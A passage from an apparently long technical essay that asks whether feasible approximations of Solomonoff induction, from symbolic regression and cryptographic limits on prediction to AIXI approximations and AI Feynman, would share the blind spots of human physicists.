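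Halving the exponent doubles the hypothesis length that a given number of operations can reach. A quantum computer that could perform as many operations as the Grok 4 training run would reach about 177 bits. With as many operations as Lloyd estimates for the whole universe, it would reach about 797 bits, which is still only a tenth of a kilobyte.

### Stepping stones

Özkural gives the example of a problem whose solution takes 400 bits to describe. Levin search would need about $2^{400}$ times the solution's running time, or some $2.6 \times 10^{120}$ trials, which he calls impossible in the observed universe. But suppose the solution consists of ten 40-bit parts that the machine can find one at a time. Each part takes about $2^{40}$ trials, so all ten take about $1.1 \times 10^{13}$, which an ordinary computer could manage if each trial were short.

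The saving depends on whether the machine can recognise each part as progress. A combination lock that clicks when each wheel reaches the right number is easy to open, but if it gives no sign until every wheel is right, one has to try all the combinations. In science, the equivalent of a click would be an intermediate theory that predicts the data better than the one before it. A good cipher gives no such sign, because a key with one wrong bit produces nonsense, as a random key does.

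Solomonoff proposed that machines should learn in this incremental way, and Özkural tested the idea. After solving each problem, his system adjusted its probabilities to make it more likely to reuse pieces of the solution. It solved six simple problems in 245 seconds, compared with 7,150 seconds when it didn't carry anything over. To compute the fourth power of a number, it reused code for squaring, applying it first to the number and then to the result. It found this solution 272 times faster than before. However, these were toy problems in a training sequence prepared for the system, and the problems of physics don't come prepared in a helpful order.

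With stepping stones, a search could find even the kilobyte program. Finding it in 100 parts of 80 bits each would take about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ trials, which is less than the Grok 4 budget if each trial takes only one step. Finding it in 200 parts of 40 bits each would take about $2 \times 10^{14}$ trials.

But a machine that finds a 400-bit program by building it from ten 40-bit parts is searching selectively. It leaves almost all 400-bit programs unexamined, and it will miss any theory whose parts don't improve predictions until they are all in place. The arithmetic therefore supports premise 2 for long hypotheses, at least when the alternative is plain enumeration. Humans and machines could also share this kind of failure, because both would depend on intermediate theories that look like progress.

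Bounded approximations and human theorists don't necessarily fail on the same theories. A machine that can try $2^{80}$ combinations at each stage can cross an 80-bit gap between one useful theory and the next, while a person who can consider a thousand ideas can cross a gap of about ten bits.

### A complete search of short formulas

For short formulas, complete search is already practical. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, generated every formula in one variable that they could build from up to ten symbols, using a variable, adjustable constants and six operations such as addition and raising to a power. This gave 5.2 million formulas, of which 134,234 were different after simplification. (Heuristic programs for finding equations examine only some of the possibilities, and on one simple test four out of five of them missed a formula that the complete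 search found.)

Exhaustive symbolic regression scores each formula by its description length, the amount of information needed to state the formula, its fitted constants and the errors that remain. A lower score is better. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) shows that this is effectively the same as calculating a Bayesian probability with a prior that favours simple formulas. The method therefore resembles Solomonoff induction, but with a class of hypotheses small enough for a computer to cover completely.

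Bartlett and colleagues applied it to the expansion of the universe. Let $x$ be the factor by which light has stretched on its way to us, so a larger $x$ means the light left earlier. In standard cosmology, the square of the expansion rate is $\theta_0 + \theta_1 x^3$, where $\theta_0$ comes from dark energy and $\theta_1 x^3$ from matter. The team tested all the formulas on 32 measurements of the expansion rate from galaxies whose ageing stars serve as clocks, and separately on 1,590 supernovae.

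The standard law ranked 39th on the galaxy data and 37th on the supernova data. Writing it more compactly raised it only to 38th and 34th. The top-ranked formulas were $\theta_0 x^2$ for the galaxies and $\theta_0 x^x$ for the supernovae. According to Desmond, the odds in their favor over the standard law are 1,240 to 1 and 136 to 1.

Desmond does not conclude that the standard law is wrong. The winning formulas are simpler, and they give nearly the same results as the standard law over most of the range covered by the data. The table compares the supernova winner with the standard law when matter makes up 31.5 per cent of the universe's energy today. Both columns of values give the square of the expansion rate relative to its present value.

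| Stretch factor $x$ | $x^x$ | Standard law | Difference in expansion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.84 | 1.75 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.21 | 12% |
| 3 | 27.0 | 9.19 | 71% |

Most of the data have $x$ below 2, and the galaxy measurements have errors of about 20 per cent. To find out whether the method could ever recover the standard law, Bartlett and colleagues generated artificial galaxy data from that law and ran the search again. With errors as large as the real ones, they needed about 1,000 measurements before the law ranked first. With errors half as large, they needed a few hundred, and with errors of 5 per cent, they needed ten.

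In the artificial case, the right answer was known and the search was sure to examine it, yet with too few measurements the search still chose another formula. More computation would not have changed this, so this kind of error is no evidence for premise 3. If a physicist had proposed $x^x$ and later had to give it up, a historian might have blamed a lack of imagination, but a physicist who had considered every short formula could have made the same mistake.

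A reasoner could at least avoid overconfidence. The top-scoring supernova formula is favored over the second by odds of only about two to one. Bartlett and colleagues point out that one can average the predictions of all the formulas, weighted by their scores, instead of choosing one. Solomonoff induction does the same with programs. The averaged prediction would become less certain at large $x$, where the formulas disagree, and someone who used only the top formula would miss that uncertainty.

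Complete search soon requires a lot of computation, even with formulas. Desmond puts a full run with ten symbols at about 200 hours of processor time, or about five seconds for each distinct formula. The time grows exponentially with the number of symbols, so he thinks that even vastly more computing power would add only about one more symbol. He expects a better algorithm to reach about 13 symbols.

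The people running the search also have to choose the symbols and decide between formulas that the data can't separate. In *Data-Driven Discovery of a Simple Phantom-Crossing Dark Energy Parametrization*, Borghetto, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) searched for a formula for how dark energy has changed over time. Their main quantity was the ratio of its pressure to its density, which is always −1 in the standard model. They enumerated 87 formulas with four symbols, and 21 of these gave a workable cosmology. One of them, $w_0/\sqrt{a}$, where $a$ is the size of the universe relative to today, beat the standard model by odds of about 100 to 1 on combined data that included one supernova catalogue. But in a related analysis with another supernova catalogue, they found no clear preference for changing dark energy.

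A second formula, $w_0 e^{-a}$, did just as well. Borghetto and colleagues focused on the first because its consequences are easier to work out by hand, which is a sensible reason to study it but not evidence that it is true.

Desmond describes a more systematic way of using human judgement. He and his colleagues searched for the energy function behind inflation, a brief burst of expansion in the very early universe. They effectively had only three measured numbers to test each formula against. The best-scoring formula was $\exp(-\exp(\exp(\exp(\phi))))$, which is unlikely to come from any sensible theory of particles, so they replaced the simplicity prior with one that favours combinations of symbols found in a catalogue of almost all published theories of inflation. The new winners looked much more reasonable to a physicist. But this prior also gives a low score to any formula that doesn't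 resemble what physicists have published, so a search that examines every formula can still reject a true one for being unfamiliar.

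## Whether a faster algorithm could do without special assumptions

Trying every program takes too long, but there might be a quicker way to get the same predictions. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to a million can be summed by multiplying 500,000 by 1,000,001 instead of doing a million additions. A comparable shortcut for Solomonoff induction would give every hypothesis its proper weight without running the programs one at a time. Premise 2 would then be false. Computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely when such a shortcut could exist, and it would require nearly all of modern cryptography to be breakable.

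### Prediction as inversion

No shortcut gets around the halting problem, so the first step is to limit running time, as Solomonoff himself suggested in 1964. Choose a number of steps $t$, feed random coin flips to a universal computer as its program, and stop it after $t$ steps. The time-bounded version of the universal prior gives a string $x$ the probability

$$Q^t(x)=\Pr_{r}\bigl[U^t(r)=x\bigr]$$

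where $r$ is a string of $t$ coin flips and $U^t(r)$ is whatever the computer $U$ prints within $t$ steps when it runs $r$. As in the original prior, a source that a program of $s$ bits can simulate, here within the time limit, gets at least about $2^{-s}$ of the weight. The program can use the coin flips that come after it as random numbers, so noisy sources count too. Strings with a high probability generally have a short program that prints them within $t$ steps. The length of the shortest such program is the string's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity.

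A computer can calculate $Q^t$ exactly, which it can't do for the original prior. But the obvious method goes through all $2^t$ strings of coin flips, which is even slower than the enumerations in the last section.

Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, replace the enumeration with inversion. The universal computer turns coin flips into data. Suppose we could reverse this process by picking at random one of the strings of coin flips that produce the data so far. Running the computer forwards on those flips prints the data again, followed by some new bits. These new bits are a fair sample from the prediction the full calculation would give, and repeating the procedure shows how probable each continuation is.

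One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to run backwards, and nobody knows whether any exist. Multiplication is a candidate. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in well under a second, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its cube. If there are no one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can invert any easily computed process on typical outputs. That includes the process by which a universal computer turns coin flips into data, so universal prediction would be efficient too.

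Conversely, one can use any one-way function to build a source of data that no efficient algorithm can predict. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) state both directions in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*: "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not." They left the proofs of this result for a final version, and Hirahara and Nanashima supplied a full proof in 2023.

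The equivalence concerns average performance. The 2023 algorithm slows down exponentially with the computational depth of the data, which is roughly how much longer the shortest fast description is than the shortest description overall. If the shortest program for some data has 100 bits but takes a billion years to run, and the shortest fast one has 1,000 bits, the depth is about 900 and the algorithm would be far too slow to use. But a fast process hardly ever produces deep data, because each extra bit of depth halves the maximum probability of getting it. In a world without one-way functions, hard cases would still exist, but people would rarely encounter them. Hirahara and Nanashima imagine extremely precise weather forecasts in such a world, and propose calling one version of it "Learnabilica".

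### A source that only the ideal reasoner can learn

Few cryptographers think we live in such a world. A pseudorandom generator shows what that means for a learner. It is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose the seed has 256 bits, a common key length in encryption, and a learner knows the generator's code and watches its output but doesn't know the seed.

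There are $2^{256}$ possible seeds, or about $10^{77}$, and each is a hypothesis about the data. Every bit of output rules out about half of those that remain. After 300 bits, the chance that any wrong seed still fits is about $2^{256}/2^{300}$, or one in 18 trillion. The ideal reasoner therefore predicts essentially every later bit correctly. If it must also learn the generator's code, it needs more data, but the limit on its total error still holds.

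If the generator is secure, a feasible learner can only guess after seeing the same 300 bits, or even 300 billion. Testing the seeds one by one won't help, because even at one operation per seed, the computation used to train Grok 4 would cover only about one seed in every $2 \times 10^{50}$.

This example shows a failure caused purely by limited computation, as premise 3 requires. The learner has enough data, since 300 bits settle the matter, and human habits play no part. Putnam's diagonal argument builds a separate sequence against each predictor, so different predictors have different blind spots. The example goes further, because no efficient predictor, human scientists included, can predict the output of a secure generator. Limited computation therefore gives all real reasoners some blind spots in common.

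But it matters what a learner does in a blind spot. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, considers all the efficiently computable models that never treat any string as wildly improbable, and asks which of them best fits a pseudorandom generator's output. He proves that the best one is almost indistinguishable from a fair coin. A learner that reached this optimum would give the next bit a probability close to one half and would be right to do so, given what it could compute. That looks very little like a physicist who holds a false theory with confidence. (Fortnow's theorem covers the optimum, however, and a badly trained learner can see patterns in pseudorandom bits just as people see them in coin flips.)

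### A predictor for every efficient source

Solomonoff's guarantee covers every computable source, whereas the 2023 algorithm is guaranteed to be fast only on most of the sources that an efficient process would produce. If one of the other sources has an $s$-bit program, the algorithm may take time exponential in $s$, which is no better than brute force. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) remove this limitation in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, but under a stronger assumption.

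The theorem assumes that an efficient algorithm can estimate how far any given string can be compressed. Given a string and a time limit, the algorithm's estimate must be at least the length of the shortest program of any kind that outputs the string, and at most slightly more than the length of the shortest one that finishes within the limit. The algorithm need not produce a program, but it could still tell the output of a pseudorandom generator from real coin flips, because the output has a short description and coin flips almost never do. The assumption is therefore false if one-way functions exist. The theorem is mainly useful for showing the obstacles to universal prediction. One part of the work, described below, needs no assumption.

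The guarantee applies to any randomised program of $s$ bits that prints a series of symbols within $t$ steps. In each round, the learner assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. Its prediction is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ if no event's assigned probability differs from the true one by more than $\varepsilon$. Given enough rounds, the prediction in a randomly chosen round is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The learner's running time is at most a fixed power of $t$.

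This guarantee counts all rounds equally, which is a weakness if the aim is to find true theories. Suppose one measurement in a thousand is precise enough to distinguish Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's. A learner that always used Newton's theory could be wrong about all of those measurements and still satisfy the guarantee with $\delta$ set at 0.01. More data permits a smaller $\delta$, but a learner can have an excellent average record and a false theory for a long time, roughly as physicists did before 1915.

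The proof extends the argument for Solomonoff's guarantee to noisy sources. Take a learner that predicts with $Q^t$, and divide the true probability of the symbol in round $i$ by the probability that the learner gave it. Let $D_i$ be the expected logarithm of this ratio, to base 2, which is zero if the learner's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. As before, the source's starting weight limits the total over all $m$ rounds, here to little more than $s$. Hence

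$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D_i \;\le\; \frac{s+c}{m}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The average error therefore shrinks in proportion to $s/m$. For a source of 10,000 bits and a million rounds, the average $D_i$ is about 0.01, and a standard inequality then implies that the learner's probabilities are off by less than 0.06 on average.

That argument shows that $Q^t$ predicts well, but not how to calculate its predictions quickly. Hirahara and Nanashima's new idea is to cut the data into blocks. The algorithm looks for programs that print only the current block, given all the earlier blocks as input, rather than programs that print everything so far. If the blocks are short, it can run random programs until one prints the part of the block seen so far, then see what that program prints next. A program that contains the ten bits it has to print is only slightly longer than ten bits, so matching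 ten bits takes a few thousand tries or some modest multiple of that, depending on the computer.

The difficulty is that a pattern may have a short description as a whole but a long one block by block. The pseudorandom generator's whole output, for example, has a short program, made up of the code and the 256-bit seed. But a fast program given only the earlier output can't recover the seed, so describing each new block takes as many bits as describing a block of coin flips. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that, if their assumption holds, this never happens on a large scale. The block-by-block descriptions of any string then add up to little more than the description of the whole, with a small overhead per block. For the full theorem, they combine this result with longer blocks and a method for inverting functions, which the same assumption provides.

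Hirahara and Nanashima need no special assumption for their result on predicting single bits to a fixed accuracy. They describe a family of efficient algorithms, with settings for accuracy and running time, and prove that it is optimal in the sense that if any efficient algorithm can predict a source's next bits, some member of the family can too. They also prove that efficient prediction is possible exactly when one can efficiently compress the data block by block. One can run the algorithm without knowing whether one-way functions exist, since it will do well on any efficiently predictable source.

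To see why the algorithm is optimal, consider a source for which a good learner exists. "Run that learner on the earlier blocks and correct its mistakes" is then a short description of each new block, and the random programs will sometimes include it. The algorithm therefore does as well as the learner, even if nobody has invented that learner.

But it has to find the learner by chance. If the learner's program is a kilobyte long, a random program will begin with it about once in $10^{2400}$ tries. This number doesn't depend on the amount of data, so in the theory of algorithms it counts as a constant and the method counts as efficient. Hirahara and Nanashima concede that the algorithm may be too slow to be practical because of "a large hidden constant". They contrast it with large language models, which work well in practice but may not be optimal in theory, and ask whether some method could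 have both advantages.

So a general algorithm can do without human judgement about which hypotheses are promising, and without losing any efficiency in the mathematical sense, but it has no prospect of finishing in practice. Premise 2 depends on the word "feasible", and this algorithm shows how far from feasible a polynomial-time algorithm can be.

### How much data any learner needs

Hirahara and Nanashima also prove a lower limit on the number of rounds. To meet the guarantee for every source of $s$ bits, a learner needs at least on the order of

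$$\frac{s}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{s}{\delta}$$

rounds, even if it has unlimited time. For $s = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first term is $10{,}000/0.01$, or one million rounds. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so this is an order of magnitude. Asking for twice the accuracy, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, raises it to four million.

The first term comes from noise. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time takes on the order of $1/0.1^2$, or 100, tosses. A source of $s$ bits can contain a table of nearly $s$ coins, each with its own bias, and show the result of one coin per round. Knowing one coin's bias doesn't help with the others, so the learner needs about 100 tosses of each.

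The second term comes from a short version of Putnam's recipe. For any learner, there is a string of $s/2$ bits in which every bit is the one to which the learner assigns the lower probability. A program of about $s/2$ bits can contain this string, print it, and then print zeros forever. The learner gets all of the first $s/2$ rounds wrong, so its share of errors can't fall below $\delta$ until there have been at least $s/(2\delta)$ rounds. For $s = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that is 50,000 rounds. The argument works even if the learner is incomputable, because the string is finite and the program only has to print it.

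These limits describe the worst source of a given length, and other sources can be easier to learn. For example, the ideal reasoner learned the pseudorandom generator's seed from about 300 bits because the generator's output has no noise. But where the limits apply, they also apply to Solomonoff induction, so the resulting errors come from too little data. A superintelligence that studied a noisy source with 10,000 bits of structure for only a thousand rounds would predict it badly, and better hardware or heuristics would not help.

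The table compares the lower limit with what the 2025 algorithms need if their assumption holds. The figures are for $s = 10{,}000$, one-bit symbols, and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, and they ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Rounds | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Any learner at all | at least about $10^6$ | unlimited |
| 2025 algorithm that has the number of rounds in advance | about $10^7$ | $t$ to a power that grows with $1/\delta$ |
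| 2025 algorithm that does not | about $10^{15}$ | a fixed power of $t$ |

For a fixed $\delta$, the algorithm in the second row needs only a constant factor more data than a learner with unlimited time. So if one could efficiently estimate how compressible strings are, limited computation would barely raise the amount of data a learner needs. But with $\delta = 0.1$, the power in the running time is some multiple of 10, and even the tenth power of a million steps is $10^{60}$.

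### Finding the best formula

Physics does not require a universal learner, and a narrower class of hypotheses might avoid these obstacles. The obvious candidate is symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, but complete search became impractical at little more than ten symbols.

Virgolin and Pissis (2022) show in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* that a much faster exact method probably doesn't exist. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

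Their proof restates a number puzzle as the problem of finding a formula that fits data. The puzzle asks whether one can reach a target by adding up given numbers, using each as often as one likes. With 6, 10 and 15, for example, one can reach 31 by using each number once, but no combination gives 29. The corresponding experiment has a single observation, in which three measured quantities are 6, 10 and 15 and the result is 31. If addition is the only operation allowed, a formula that fits perfectly exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, in this case $x_1+x_2+x_3$. An algorithm that always found the best-fitting formula quickly would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and the puzzle is a well-known hard problem. Virgolin and Pissis extend the proof to formulas with adjustable constants by adding a second observation, in which every quantity and the result are zero, so the constant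 must also be zero. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, reach the same conclusion from a problem about networks.

The result fits what Virgolin and Pissis report about existing programs, which either use heuristics that don't guarantee the best formula or find the best formula only within a small, restricted set.

The theorem is weak evidence about science, though. It shows that some instances are hard, and the ones in the proof consist of one or two observations with specially chosen numbers. The puzzle also becomes hard only with many enormous numbers. No physicist would accept a law of nature on the basis of one observation, and the proof does not show that the data physicists collect lead to hard instances. The theorem also leaves out simplicity, since it concerns only finding the closest fit.

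Theorists want a compact theory as well as accurate predictions, and the demand for compactness may create difficulties of its own. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, study how hard it is to estimate the length of the shortest program that correctly labels most of a set of examples. The difficulty depends on how accurate the estimate must be relative to $\ell$, a measure of how much extra help a program needs to generate the examples. Estimating the length to within a factor slightly smaller than $\ell$ is NP-hard. If the allowed factor is a sufficiently large constant times $\ell$, the task is hard on typical inputs exactly when one-way functions exist.

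Nobody has closed the small gap between those two factors. It therefore remains possible that cryptography is impossible and machines can predict almost everything well, but are still mediocre theorists because they cannot determine how short the best explanation is.

### Whether physical laws resemble ciphers

The natural reply is that nobody designed physical laws to be hard to discover. Cryptographers design generators so that partial knowledge of the seed is useless, and Virgolin and Pissis chose their numbers to encode a hard puzzle. A learner might therefore find physical laws easily even though it would fail on a cipher.

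Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) make this reply more specific in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* They argue that neural networks succeed, even though they can feasibly approximate only a tiny share of all possible functions, because physics tends to produce functions with special properties, including symmetry, locality and low-order equations. Such functions need exponentially fewer parameters than functions in general.

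A ring of 100 small magnets, each pointing up or down, shows how large the saving can be. A theory of the ring has to give the energy of every arrangement.

- With no restrictions, the theory needs a separate number for each of the $2^{100}$ arrangements, or about $10^{30}$ numbers.
- If the energy is a polynomial of order two, so that it depends only on single magnets and pairs, 5,051 numbers are enough.
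- If each magnet also affects only its immediate neighbours, which is locality, the theory needs 100 numbers for the magnets, 100 for the neighbouring pairs, and one constant.
- If the law is the same all the way round the ring, which is a symmetry, three numbers remain.

A student could estimate three numbers from a modest set of measurements. The student doesn't search through $10^{30}$ possibilities, because the assumptions have already ruled out nearly all of them.

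However, a short description isn't necessarily easy to find. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) makes this objection to Lin and colleagues. It argues that the interesting question is how a network finds the functions that work, such as one that recognises a dog from pixels, and that showing useful functions form a small class doesn't answer it. The pseudorandom generator strengthens the objection, since its output also has a very short description. The ring of magnets is easy because the predictions improve gradually as each number gets closer to its true value, which doesn't happen with a cipher. The reply therefore works only if physical laws are like the magnets in this respect. Low-order equations with a few constants usually are, at least once somebody has chosen the right quantities to measure, which is often the hard part.

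Known laws are also a biased sample, because they are the ones physicists were able to find. If some process in nature worked like a secure generator, physicists would have recorded its output as noise. For instance, if a generator with a hidden seed set the times of radioactive decays, no feasible analysis of those times would reveal it. So the simplicity of known physics doesn't show that everything in nature is easy to learn. It is better evidence about the laws that matter here, since a pattern that no feasible learner can detect can't lead humans or machines to a false theory.

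An encrypted radio signal obeys the laws of electromagnetism, but a learner that knew those laws perfectly still couldn't predict the next bit of the message. Simple laws allow complicated data, so even a superintelligence that knew all of fundamental physics would face sources it could not learn.

### What is left of premise 2

Premise 2 held that every feasible approximation must leave most hypotheses unexamined. If one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers assume, something close to this is true. No feasible learner can match the ideal on every source that a short, fast program could produce. This limit applies even to methods that nobody has invented yet, whereas the earlier argument ruled out only enumeration. The existence of one-way functions is unproven, but an AI system that overcame this limit could also break most of the world's encryption, and that ability would probably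 become known.

The argument from boundedness needs a stronger form of the premise, that feasible learners have to select hypotheses as human theorists do, and this stronger form fails. The theorems don't determine which efficient sources a learner must give up. One machine could cover all low-order equations and nothing else, and another could sample programs at random until its budget ran out. Neither would use a physicist's sense of which theories are plausible. The blind spots that computational limits force on every learner are patterns that look like coin flips, and a good learner makes uncertain predictions about those. Showing that machines will also share our confident mistakes requires examining how actual systems choose their hypotheses.

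## How working systems choose which hypotheses to consider

A physicist who wants a new theory usually thinks of a few candidates, often by changing an existing theory, then works out what each one predicts and drops most of them. It is fair to call this heuristic search. Learning programs also leave most hypotheses unexamined, but many of them never pick out candidates.

A designer can restrict a program to a class of hypotheses that the program can cover completely, or have it search a larger class by rules of thumb, much as a physicist does. The designer can also train a neural network to predict data, and the trained network gives answers without explicitly comparing hypotheses. How closely a system resembles a physicist depends on which of these methods it uses and where its rules came from.

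### An agent that averages over trees

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built a working version of AIXI, the ideal agent based on Solomonoff induction. They restricted its hypotheses from all programs to the trees of context tree weighting, which predict each bit from the bits just before it. In several of their tests, the trees could look back up to 96 bits. The number of different trees within that limit has about $10^{28}$ digits. The agent still averages over all of them exactly, and it updates only about a hundred nodes of a stored tree for each new bit.

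This works because every tree has only two options at each point. It can stop looking back and use one estimate for all the cases that reach that point, or it can look one bit further back and treat the two resulting cases separately. The method gives each option half the weight:

$$P(n)=\tfrac12\,S(n)+\tfrac12\,P(n0)\,P(n1)$$

Here $n$ is a context, such as "the last bit was a 0", and $n0$ and $n1$ are the two contexts that also specify the bit before that. $P(n)$ is the probability that the average over all trees gives to the bits that followed context $n$, and $S(n)$ is the probability that a single running estimate gives to the same bits. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, that estimate's probability that the next bit is 1 is $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$, which is close to Laplace's rule. At the maximum look-back, $P(n)$ equals $S(n)$.

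Suppose the data are 010101010 and the maximum look-back is one bit. The first bit serves only as context, so there are eight bits to predict. A tree that doesn't look back uses only the overall counts, four 1s and four 0s, and gives the eight bits a probability of about 0.0011. A tree that looks back one bit counts separately what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. Since a 1 always follows a 0 and a 0 always follows a 1, it gives the eight bits a probability of about 0.075. The two trees started with equal weight, so the second now has 98.6 per cent of the total, and the weighted average gives the next bit an 89 per cent chance of being a 1, compared with 45 per cent under Laplace's rule.

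The agent's failures are easier to interpret because it averages over every tree in its class instead of using a rule of thumb to choose which ones to examine. Veness and colleagues adapt the proof of Solomonoff's guarantee to show that this average predicts well if any model in the class does. If the agent keeps predicting badly, the class therefore contains no good model. A physicist's failure to find a theory is harder to interpret, because the physicist may have overlooked a good one within reach.

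The agent uses heuristic search to plan its actions, although it isn't selective about hypotheses. It samples possible futures, focusing more on actions that have looked promising so far. In one test, the agent had to sit and listen for a tiger behind one of two doors, then stand up and open the other door. It earned an average reward of 3.97 per step, compared with a loss of 0.97 for a simpler planner that used the same learned model.

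With enough experience, the agent came close to optimal play in eight small games. It needed 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with one predictable habit, and five million steps of a poker game with three cards. In a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ possible states, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. The designers had already reduced its observations to 16 bits of information per step, including whether there was a wall on each side.

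Rathmanner and Hutter call the agent an efficient approximation of AIXI. It keeps the averaging and the preference for simple models but drops nearly all of AIXI's hypotheses. In Yudkowsky's alien message, each row of a frame has 16,384 bits, so a tree limited to the previous 96 bits can't compare a point with the one above it. A physicist would make that comparison within minutes. The agent would therefore miss the message's structure because of a limit that no human theorist has.

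### Programs that look for equations

Exhaustive symbolic regression can try every formula only up to a length of about ten symbols. Programs that look for longer formulas need rules of thumb, and their designers have taken many of these from physics.

Schmidt and Lipson's *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009) describes a program that starts with random formulas, keeps the ones that score best, and alters and combines them to make new ones. The program searched measurements of swinging pendulums and of weights on springs for invariants, which are quantities that stay constant while a system moves, such as energy when friction is negligible.

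A formula that always equals 7 is also constant, so the program had to reject trivial answers. It did this by checking whether a formula predicts how one variable changes with another. For a weight on a spring, with suitable units for the position $x$ and the speed $v$, the quantity $x^2+v^2$ is constant. When $x$ is 3 and $v$ is 4, a rise of 0.01 in $x$ must come with a fall of 0.0075 in $v$, and the program can check this against the data. A formula that always equals 7 makes no such prediction. The program found energy laws this way for several systems, including the chaotic double pendulum.

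In an online discussion, someone cited this result as evidence for the claims in *That Alien Message*. A critic replied that it was like giving a machine 89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis and being surprised when it found the last one. The researchers had supplied positions and velocities instead of video, chosen heavy moving parts so that air resistance hardly mattered, and told the program what kind of law to look for. Yudkowsky called the result "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that it did not support his claim about superintelligence.

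The person who raised the example answered that a human given the same raw numbers would need years to find the conserved quantity by hand. That may well be true, but it concerns the speed of the search after people had narrowed it, and the narrowing matters more for premise 4. Physicists took centuries to learn that conserved quantities are worth looking for, and a program built to look for them will search where physicists would.

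Later programs borrowed more from human theorists. *Toward an Artificial Intelligence Physicist for Unsupervised Learning* (Wu and Tegmark, 2019) describes a program built around four strategies with a long history in physics: dividing a problem into parts, preferring simple theories, unifying theories, and reusing old theories on new problems. The program learned from the paths of objects through simulated worlds in which different regions had different laws, such as gravity in one and electromagnetism in another. Its prediction errors were typically about a billion times smaller than those of an ordinary neural network of similar complexity.

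Udrescu and Tegmark (2020) went further in *AI Feynman*. One of their examples is Newton's law of gravitation, with the distance written in coordinates:

$$F=\frac{G\,m_1m_2}{(x_2-x_1)^2+(y_2-y_1)^2+(z_2-z_1)^2}$$

This formula has nine variables and about 20 symbols, far too many for a complete search. The program received a table of values and simplified the problem in stages.

| Rule from physics | What the program does | Variables left |
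|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | starts with the full table | 9 |
| Units must match on both sides | replaces the variables with ratios, such as $m_2/m_1$ | 6 |
| Only differences in position matter | replaces two pairs of coordinates with their differences | 4 |
| Some factors are independent | splits off the ratio of the masses | 1 and 3 |
| Laws are often low-order polynomials | fits one part directly and the other after inverting it | none |

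To find the symmetry in the third row, the program trains a neural network to approximate the unknown function. It then tests whether the network's output stays the same when both coordinates shift by the same amount. The rule determines which patterns the program checks for, but this test keeps it from forcing a symmetry on the data. If a law had none of these properties, the program would have to try formulas by brute force.

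AI Feynman found all 100 equations in a test set from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software had found 71. On a harder set, it raised the success rate from 15 to 90 per cent. Human physicists discovered every equation in the lectures, so a test of this kind can't detect a blind spot that the program shares with physicists.

*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent program that starts with less knowledge of physics. The program defines its own concepts and reuses them in later laws. From noisy data on mechanics problems, it rediscovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. But its designers took from human science the method of building up concepts and extending old laws to new cases.

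### Networks that answer without searching

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. The networks saw only the output and had to predict each symbol from the ones before it.

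Random sampling produces short programs more often than long ones, in the same proportions as the weights in Solomonoff induction. If nine in ten sampled outputs that begin with 0101 continue with a 0, a network gets the best average score by giving the 0 a probability of 90 per cent, which is also what a weighted vote of the programs would give. A network with enough capacity and perfect training would therefore reproduce the predictions of a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction, without running any of the programs when it makes a prediction.

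Actual networks only partly achieve this. Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained some on data from random context trees, for which context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and the largest one they trained matched those predictions. So a network can learn to reproduce an exact average over a whole class of hypotheses without being programmed to calculate one.

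Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on data generated by random programs. Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for such data, so they compared the networks with a loose benchmark calculated from the programs that produced the data. The networks beat the benchmark but did worse when the programs were longer. Transformers trained on this data also did slightly better on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal.

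The amount of training suggests one reason for caution. The networks trained on 64 million sequences, in 500,000 rounds of 128. A program that random sampling produces with probability $2^{-40}$ had about a one in 17,000 chance of appearing even once. To predict its output, a network would have to generalise from other programs.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also found a way to sample programs that raised the share with interesting output by a factor of 137. They proved that designers can change the sampling probabilities without losing universality in the limit, as long as every program keeps some chance of appearing. With finite training, however, the choice of probabilities strongly affects what the network learns. A designer's sense of what is interesting can therefore shape a network that contains no explicit rules of thumb.

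### Language models as approximations

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) argues that training a language model approximates the universal prior, and that the trained model's predictions approximate those of Solomonoff induction.

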